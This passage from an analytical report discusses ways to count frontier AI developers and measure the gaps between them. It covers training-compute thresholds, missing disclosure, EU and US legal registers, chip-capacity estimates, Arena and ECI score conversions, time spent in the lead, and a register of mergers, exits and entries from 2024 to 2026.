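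The forecast also depends on the assumed share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest model, which Kumar and Manning vary. If that share is half, at most two developers can train a model of that size, and if it is 5%, as many as 20 can. They expected more developers to reach the frontier and gave xAI, Mistral and Inflection as examples of newcomers, although Inflection had already dropped out.

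A moving threshold can't show a slowdown either. If all developers stop scaling up, the ratios between their runs stay the same, and so does the count. The count can even rise during a slowdown. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP and a smaller developer's is 8 × 10^25, just under a threshold of one tenth of the largest run. If the leader postpones its next run while the smaller developer doubles its own to 1.6 × 10^26, the count rises by one even though the frontier has slowed.

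Epoch AI uses a different moving rule in its database. Its *Large-scale AI models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Because the number of places is fixed, the useful figure is how many different developers hold them. If two developers held all five, training at the largest scale would be highly concentrated.

### How the forecasts have held up

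Forecasts for the 10^25 FLOP threshold have been close so far. Kumar and Manning's model gives 23 AI models above it at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. For the end of 2025 it gives 45, with a range from 32 to 64. Epoch AI's list already had 33 by mid-2025, or 55 counting all the doubtful ones.

There is less evidence about models above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning expected between 3 and 11 such models by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 10 by 2026. Published estimates put three models above this threshold, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, which is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest that Epoch AI lists as known.

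Part of the shortfall may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes growing scepticism within AI companies about ever larger pre-training runs, particularly after the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Companies put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer, evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If large runs bring small gains, developers have good reason to delay them and can stay at the frontier without crossing the next threshold.

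Undocumented large runs may account for the rest of the shortfall. The best available figures for 2026 are outsiders' guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a developer used 300 megawatts of its computing power, enough for about 200,000 H100s, on a single run. Three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which the post treats as a reasonable size for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure for "probably Mythos 5" and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

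One or two models above 10^27 would fit Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two by the end of 2026. But the estimate depends on the guess of 300 megawatts, and a company with one or two gigawatts in total could have done a run twice as large. The forecasts of 24 to 30 models above 10^26 by the turn of the year are even harder to check, because developers have disclosed little about the models that would count.

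### The loss of disclosure

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked whether training compute estimates exist for 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight and 27 are closed. All the open-weight systems have an estimate, but 19 of the closed systems do not, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and calls them a sample rather than a census, so the share of closed systems without an estimate may differ across the whole industry. Still, these are important systems, and the lack of estimates for the closed 2026 releases is a serious concern for anyone using a compute threshold.

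Costa points out that disclosure depends on whether a model is open, on the developer's habits and on the date, so an analyst can't treat missing compute figures as random. Most leading models are closed. If an analyst counted only developers with a documented training run above 10^25 FLOP in the past year, closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could drop out of the count while still leading the field. The resulting fall would look like consolidation, even though only what companies published had changed.

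The trend in the largest runs has the same problem. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year is close to the 4.6-fold growth in its 2025 projection, which suggests that growth has continued at about the same rate. But Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025". If growth had slowed in late 2025, the published trend might not show it yet.

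Analysts should therefore classify each developer as above the threshold, below it or unknown, and publish the count as a range. They could narrow the range by assuming that a developer that crossed the threshold in 2025 and has since released stronger models still trains at that scale. This assumption is usually safe, but it relies on capability scores, so the compute count would no longer be an independent indicator.

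### Legal registers

Regulators could fill the gap because they can demand figures that outsiders have to guess. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk.

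Most of this information stays with the regulator. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, shows that developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the computing resources used in training, but confidentiality rules protect it. Developers have to publish only a summary of the content they trained on, which does not reveal the amount of compute.

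The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*). The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect only on 2 August 2026, and that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

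A published list would make it easy to count developers, but it would have the faults of any fixed threshold, and at 10^25 FLOP it would soon be long. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so the list could include more than large training runs. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model of proteins trained with 10^24 FLOP. A biology company could then join the list without being near the frontier of general AI. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the list would shrink even if no developer had stopped competing.

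California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires developers that have crossed the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year to publish their safety frameworks, and it also requires reports on new frontier models. But it creates no public register of training runs, and developers do not have to publish their compute. An outsider can only infer from a published framework that a company meets both conditions, and that inference is uncertain because a company can publish a framework voluntarily.

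New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to register with the state. If New York publishes the names, the list will be the closest thing to an official count of developers, because the other laws focus on models and safety documents.

| Law | Who is covered | What the public can see | Use for a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Summary of training content; a list of models, once the Commission publishes it | Can be grouped by developer, but the threshold is low |
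| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26; strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Names can be inferred; compute can't |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Safety frameworks, from 2027; possibly the names of registered developers | Counts companies directly, but misses those with little revenue |

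None of these laws covers the whole world. Kumar and Manning observe that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in another jurisdiction, such as China. A Chinese developer could therefore reach the frontier without appearing in any of these records, or disappear from them by withdrawing from the European market.

The regulators' own figures could also be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to check whether reported compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed all relevant runs. Developers could stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model or by splitting training across reporting boundaries. These problems matter less for a count than for enforcement, since most leading developers are far above 10^25 and gain little by underreporting. They matter more for a company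 close to the threshold.

### Counting chips instead of training runs

A developer that keeps its training runs secret still needs data centres, electricity and contracts with cloud companies, all of which leave traces. Epoch AI's estimates of five developers' computing capacity draw on these. Epoch AI (2026) converts different chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, so that a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. It then combines figures for power, spending and data centres in a simulation that produces a median and a 90% interval. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

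| Developer | Median, H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Median as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 57% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 35% |

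The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. Google's interval is wide because the company divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products, and outsiders have to guess the proportions.

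Chip estimates have an advantage over lists of models because they can go down. If a developer gives up its data centres, its estimate will fall in the next set of figures, whereas Inflection's old training runs will stay on the record. Chip estimates also track who uses the chips rather than who owns them. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. A table of owners would have shown no change. SpaceXAI was still competing, however, and by November 2026 its Colossus 2 site had grown to about 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

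The estimates are less useful for showing who has crossed a particular threshold, because they include chips that serve customers. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, and in 2024 only about a tenth of its research spending went on final training runs. Those proportions would leave about 5% of its compute for final runs. If each of the five developers put that share of a year's compute into one model, using 16-bit numbers and running its chips at a third of their peak speed, SpaceXAI could train a model with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI one with about 9 × 10^26. All five would pass 10^26, but none would pass 10^27. With 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, every developer except SpaceXAI would pass 10^27. The count at the higher threshold therefore depends on the number format, which developers seldom disclose.

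The table also covers only five developers, all American, which Epoch AI chose in advance. Epoch AI says this reflects how far its research has progressed, and that leading Chinese developers belong in the table in principle. Until it adds them, the table can show one of the five leaving the frontier but not a newcomer joining it. Epoch AI also took until September 2026 to publish its estimates for December 2025, so they would not have shown a developer giving up half its chips because of a funding freeze in January 2026.

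## Measuring the gap between leading developers

Leaderboards give a quicker reading than estimates of chips or training compute because testers often publish a model's score within days of its release. The meaning of a gap between two scores depends on whether they come from people's votes or from benchmark results. Neither kind of score has a natural zero.

### Ratings from votes

On Arena, a visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, because it gives the share of contests that the higher-rated model should win. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

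expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, and 91% of the time against one rated 400 points lower. A statistical fit finds the ratings whose expected win rates best match the votes, so beating a strong opponent raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the rating of each developer's best model in March 2026. The formula converts these ratings into win rates.

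| Developer | Rating | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | | |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |
| Mistral | 1,416 | 87 | 62% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | 72% |

The top four developers were within 22 points of each other, compared with about 97 points in the previous year's report. The leader's expected win rate against the fourth developer therefore fell from about 64% to 53%. The developers may have become more equal, but ordinary requests may also have become too easy to distinguish them, since people vote on tone and layout when both answers are correct.

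Stanford HAI also expresses gaps as percentages. The best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, 1,464, and the report gives this 39-point gap as 2.7% (39 divided by 1,464). The percentage is meaningless because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become 8.4%, though no win rate would change. The figure to report is the American model's expected share of the votes between the two, which is 56% on either scale.

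### Scores fitted across benchmarks

Capability indexes have to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
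- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. It is high when the tasks are all about equally hard.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on the paper's scale. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the equation predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score 3% and 65%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on one test and 62 on the other, so raw benchmark scores are a poor measure of how far apart two models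 are.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by making the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with other models. The Elo formula has the same S shape, but it compares a model with another model instead of with a benchmark.

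The fit can't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does halving every C and D while doubling every α. Epoch AI therefore fixed two ECI values by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, though a difference of 10 points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

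When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research group. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure, a weighted average of nine test results. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight. One of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%, so a 100-point Elo lead on that test adds only 0.75 points to the index.

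Points on the two indexes are therefore not interchangeable, and the indexes can show different leads for the same model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model. On the ECI, it was only one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani.

Models also have different strengths, which a single capability score doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. More coding in the benchmark mix would therefore favour Anthropic, and more image tasks would favour Google.

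### Converting points into months

To convert an index gap into a lag, divide it by the pace of the frontier:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / pace in points per year

The ECI frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, one point equals about 0.8 months of progress, so a developer 5 points below the frontier is about four months behind.

Ho and colleagues estimate the pace at 0.55 of their units per year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The 20 ECI points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 0.84 of those units, so the pace is about 13 ECI points a year, with a range from 11 to 16. An 8-point gap could therefore represent six to nine months.

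Applying the method to each developer's best ECI score from spring 2024 to February 2026 gives these lags:

| Developer | Smallest lag, months | Largest lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
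| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

These lags compare each developer with a straight line through the frontier's scores. A negative lag means a model was ahead of the line when it came out.

Anthropic's smallest and largest lags both fall in February 2025, because it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month. A developer's lag grows by one month every month between releases, then drops immediately at the next release, so a graph of the lag over time has a sawtooth shape.

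A single measurement of a developer's lag depends heavily on where the developer is in its release cycle. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one is two months behind the frontier on release day. Its lag rises from two months to eight before the next release, then drops back to two. A rule that counts only developers within six months of the frontier would exclude it for the last two months of every cycle, although each new model is no further behind than the last. Comparing the lag on successive release days avoids this problem. If those lags grow from two months to four and then six, the developer is falling behind.

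Mistral and Meta had their largest lags in February 2026, the last month covered, so no release had yet reduced them. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored 154.6, between the scores of two models that had led the index in November and December 2025. That cut Meta's lag from more than 19 months to four or five.

Epoch AI avoids some of the noise by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It judged significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and refitting the index each time. By this method, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and 8 points. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score, which is closer to the 6.4 months that simple division gives. The reported lag therefore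 depends partly on whether an open model counts as having caught up when its score is lower but not significantly so.

### The gap between the United States and China

Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Epoch AI, however, found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

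Converting the Arena gap into months removes much of the disagreement. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. If ratings a year apart are comparable, the 39-point gap in March 2026 amounts to a lag of about five months. That lag can look negligible to voters, who would still prefer the Chinese model 44% of the time.

The ECI showed a somewhat longer lag at the same date. In mid-March 2026 the leader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.9 points in the scores Epoch AI published that summer. The best Chinese model on the index was apparently Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with 148.4. At 15 points a year, the 9.5-point gap is nearly eight months.

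The remaining difference may be partly because Arena measures which answer people prefer, while the ECI gives more weight to hard benchmarks, where weaker models have more room to fail. The two leaderboards also don't cover the same models, and Dola-Seed, the best Chinese model on Arena, may not have had enough benchmark results for an ECI score.

The claim that the gap has closed comes partly from early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 Arena points of OpenAI's o1. On the ECI, R1 scored above o1-mini, which had led from September 2024, but below o1, which took the lead in December. In January 2025, R1's lag was therefore four months counting from the release of o1-mini, but only one month counting from the release of o1. Any lag measured this way is uncertain by about the time between one leader's release and the next.

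The gap can fairly be called small for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is large enough to affect a count of frontier developers. Under a six-month lag rule, the best Chinese developer in March 2026 would have been counted using Arena's figures but not using the ECI's.

### Time at the top

The length of time a model leads is another possible indicator. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

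The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "has changed hands 17 times", but that figure counts changes of model, often between models from the same developer. Sorting the models by release date and score shows only eight changes of developer.

| Developer in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
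| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 187 by mid-June 2026 |

OpenAI led for about 80% of this period. About half the changes in the leading model were OpenAI replacing its own, for example o3 with o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro. Rapid changes in the leading model are evidence of frequent releases, and can occur with very little competition.

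A leader's stay in first place is unusually long if it lasts more than about three times the average. This threshold assumes that the leader is equally likely to lose its place on any given day, so the probability that a stay lasts longer than t days is e^(−t/T), where T is the average stay in days. This probability falls to 5% when t = T × ln 20, or about 3T.

Seventeen models held the lead over about 840 days, for an average of 49 days each. At that rate, a model would have a 5% chance of leading for at least 148 days, or about five months. GPT-4 had earlier led for 352 days, which would have a probability below one in a thousand at this later rate. The leading developer changed eight times in the same 840 days, or once every 105 days on average, so a developer would have a 5% chance of leading for at least 315 days, or about ten months. OpenAI had led for 187 days by June 2026, which is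 not unusual at that rate.

If each stay has a 5% chance of passing five months, there is a 58% chance that at least one of 17 will do so by luck. Real stays have been more regular than the assumption implies, though, since none of the 17 reached 100 days. Five months is therefore a reasonable point to start looking for a cause, but a stay that long doesn't prove that anything has changed.

A leader can keep its place because its rivals are too weak to overtake it, or because no developer, including the leader, is producing much better models. If rivals are weak, the gap below the leader is large, and the leader may still be improving its own models. If the whole frontier has stalled, rivals can be close behind, but no new model raises the best score.

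GPT-4's year in the lead showed signs of both a wide gap between developers and slow progress at the frontier. Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 6.5 points below GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, released that December, scored 9 points below. But when Claude 3 Opus took the lead, it scored only one point above GPT-4, so the best score had barely risen in nearly a year. Missing data may exaggerate this stall, because Epoch AI's table has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. If GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-4, then GPT-4 led for about eight months, although OpenAI still led for 352 days.

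Refitting the index can also change which developer appears to have led in the past. In the scores that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 155.9, which would have put Google in the lead for two weeks in February and March 2026. In the later scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 155.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex still has 155.9, so Google never leads in that period. Claude Fable 5 also lost its lead in the later scores, with 161.0 points against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, though their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

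With the earlier scores, the leading developer would have changed ten or eleven times instead of eight. An observer should save the scores as first published and treat a lead of less than a point as a tie.

### Gaps that change without a change in competition

**Revisions of the index.** Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index moved Moonshot from 3 points behind the leader to 12. This also widened the gap between closed and open-weight models by 9 points, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model. Moonshot had announced the model as open-weight but had not yet released its weights. If only models with released weights are counted as open-weight, the gap was 26 points.

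The new weights and scores from Artificial Analysis help explain the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions with a weight of 10%, a difference that accounts for 3.1 points of the gap. They scored 59% and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks with a weight of 15%, which accounts for another 3.8 points. More than half of the 12-point gap therefore came from one new test and one revised test. Kimi had the best score of any model on a third test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a different set of weights would have produced a much smaller gap.

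The wider gap may still be more accurate than the old one. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks, which would make the gap look too small until new tests arrive. But even if version 5 corrected such an error, the error had built up earlier, so the jump should not be recorded as a new loss of competition. An observer can avoid this mistake by scoring old and new models on the same version, or by using the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis fits with item response theory, the family of methods the ECI also belongs to.

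Many models let the user choose how much computation to spend on an answer. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, and the higher setting cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus and Kimi. At low effort, Opus would have ranked below Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

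The revision also changed how much a model's effort setting affects its score. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the range of scores across settings doubled from 10 points to 20. Comparing every model at its maximum setting best fits a definition of the frontier as the best capability shown, but it ignores cost. Sol at maximum effort scored 3 points below Opus for about an eighth of the price. If a shock made computation scarce, developers might stop offering their most expensive settings, and scores would drop even though the models had not changed.

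A developer can privately test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticised this practice. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, developers also have unequal access to Arena's data, and training on such data improves performance on Arena-style tests. High ratings may therefore partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Arena disputed the criticism, replying that any developer may submit models for testing and that it is not treating other developers unfairly when one chooses to submit more.

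To see how much selection could matter, suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will, on average, be about 15 points too high by luck. That is two thirds of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026. Arena can remove this error by rating the published version only on new votes. New votes would not remove the advantage of tailoring a model to voters' tastes, because that model would win more contests on Arena even if it were no better at anything else.

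Critics made a related accusation against Meta in 2025, saying that it had used specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its rankings and might have trained on benchmark questions. Meta disputed this. A rating helps in counting frontier developers only if it belongs to the model that the developer released.

**Models held back from release.** Capability scores cover only the models that testers can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI reports that selected partners used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities before any public release. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead on the ECI, 5 points above the best Anthropic model that had been scored, which looked like a four-month lag. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, and the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Much of Anthropic's apparent lag in April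 was therefore probably a delay in release.

A leaderboard that keeps a withdrawn model at the top can also overstate the gap between developers' available models. In mid-June, for example, Artificial Analysis still listed Fable 5 first on one of its main tests while noting that the model was unavailable.

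## Recording mergers, exits and entries

Leaderboard scores can show that a developer has fallen behind, but not why. The developer may have sold itself to a rival, lost its researchers or changed its plans, or it may be between releases. A register of corporate events can supply the reason, and it can record a change of control before any scores change.

### What to record

The register should have one row per event, because a company can go through several. Each row gives the date of the announcement and, if the developer stopped training frontier models, the date it stopped. It also gives who controls the model's weights (its trained parameters), the staff and the chips afterwards, whether frontier training continued, and how the event changed the count.

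The end of training often has no exact date. Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, announced a deal with Google on 2 August 2024. The company planned "greater use of third-party LLMs [large language models] alongside our own", according to its statement, quoted in Willison (2024). Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* reports that its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that October that the company had largely abandoned the race to build such models. The row should therefore give a range, August to October 2024.

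Each row also needs a grade for its evidence. Epoch AI marks every figure in its company database as "Confident" or "Likely", depending on the source and how specific the report is. An official announcement ranks higher than an anonymous leak, although Epoch AI warns that companies sometimes make false claims.

Six types of event cover most cases.

| Type | What happens | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
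| Full acquisition | One company buys another outright | −1 if both were frontier developers; 0 if an outsider buys one and keeps it training |
| Licence-and-hire deal | A company licenses a developer's technology and hires its key staff, but doesn't buy the developer | −1 if a frontier developer stops training as a result |
| Merger inside one owner's group | The same person or company controls both sides | 0 |
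| End of base-model training | A developer stops pre-training large models but stays in business | −1 if it was at the frontier |
| Bankruptcy | A company seeks a court's protection from its creditors | −1 only if it was at the frontier and stops training |
| Entry | A new developer raises money or releases a model | +1 only once its models reach the frontier |

### Ten events from 2024 to 2026

| Event | Date | Type | Frontier training | Change in count |
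|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft hires Inflection's staff | 19 March 2024 | Licence-and-hire | Stopped | −1 |
| Amazon hires Adept's leaders | June 2024 | Licence-and-hire | None before | 0 |
| Google hires Character.AI's founders | 2 August 2024 | Licence-and-hire | None before | 0 |
| 01.AI gives up very large models | January 2025 | End of base-model training | Stopped, if it had begun | 0 or −1 |
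| xAI buys X | 28 March 2025 | Merger inside one group | Continued | 0 |
| xAI comes within a month of the frontier | July 2025 | Entry | Under way | +1 |
| SpaceX buys xAI | 2 February 2026 | Merger inside one group | Continued | 0 |
| Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1 billion | April 2026 | Entry, by funding only | None yet | 0 |
| SpaceX moves to buy Cursor | By July 2026 | Full acquisition | None at Cursor | 0 |
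| Character.AI files for bankruptcy | 12 October 2026 | Bankruptcy | None before | 0 |

Only one of the ten events, Microsoft's deal with Inflection, clearly lowered the count. Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, survived as a company, so a list of company names would have shown no change. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a decision summary from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including two of the founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is the core of such a business. It concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models, and treated the deal as a merger.

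The same reasoning suggests that when the weights stay with one company and the staff go to another, the developer should be recorded as having moved with the staff. A developer without its team can keep selling its last model but will struggle to train the next one.

Recording the deal as −1 also requires Inflection to have been at the frontier. Its largest training run used about 10^25 FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-4's and well above a threshold of one tenth of the largest run at the time. The CMA found Pi broadly comparable to many of its competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. But the CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and its rivals did not regard it as a serious constraint. A developer's exit from the frontier can therefore lower the count with little loss of competition.

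In a similar deal, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and other members of its team, and licensed its technology. Adept had trained its own models for software agents, but it was not among the leading developers of general-purpose models, so its row gets a zero.

Character.AI gets a zero for both its 2024 deal with Google and its later bankruptcy. In the deal, its two founders rejoined Google, which took a non-exclusive licence to its language models. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) compared the arrangement to deals by Microsoft and Amazon. Character.AI had pre-trained its own models, but no independent score placed them near the frontier. It had stopped competing to build large models long before it went bankrupt.

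The bankruptcy still changes who controls the weights. Character.ai filed under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models, at just over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, so the register should mark the new owner as provisional.

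The bids total about 2% of the $2.7 billion that Google's deal was worth in 2024. Much of the company's value had probably left with its founders, although lawsuits had also damaged it. Treating the bankruptcy as the exit would have dated the company's departure from model-building two years late.

01.AI is harder to code because its effect on the count depends on the roster's rule. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, told Chinese media in January 2025 that the company would stop pre-training very large models and concentrate on smaller, cheaper ones. A roster based on votes might have included 01.AI, since its Yi-Lightning model had reached about sixth place on Arena a few months earlier, and in that case the count falls by one. A roster based on compute doesn't change, because Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has none from 01.AI. Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, reportedly turned to medicine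 in 2025. A developer that narrows its field like this may keep training models, so its exit from the general frontier may have no clear date.

Two of the zeros are for mergers between companies that Elon Musk already controlled. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, describes both xAI's purchase of the social network X and SpaceX's purchase of xAI as transactions "between entities under common control". Musk was to hold about 82% of SpaceX's votes after the listing. xAI also kept training models. PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* quotes a May 2026 post in which Musk announced that a new base model for Grok, xAI's chatbot, had finished training. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, five months after SpaceX bought it (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). The register should list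 the old and new names together.

Another of Musk's companies, Tesla, was in merger talks with SpaceX in November 2026. The merger would not change the count, because Tesla is not on any of the frontier rosters and Musk would still control SpaceXAI. Parekh estimates that he could hold about 74% of the combined company's votes.

### Entry by funding and entry by capability

Investors have put large sums into companies that hope to reach the frontier. Ineffable Intelligence, founded in late 2025 by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. AMI Labs, which is pursuing an alternative to language models, raised $1.03 billion. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection had each raised at least $2 billion by the end of 2025. Including these five companies would double a count of five developers.

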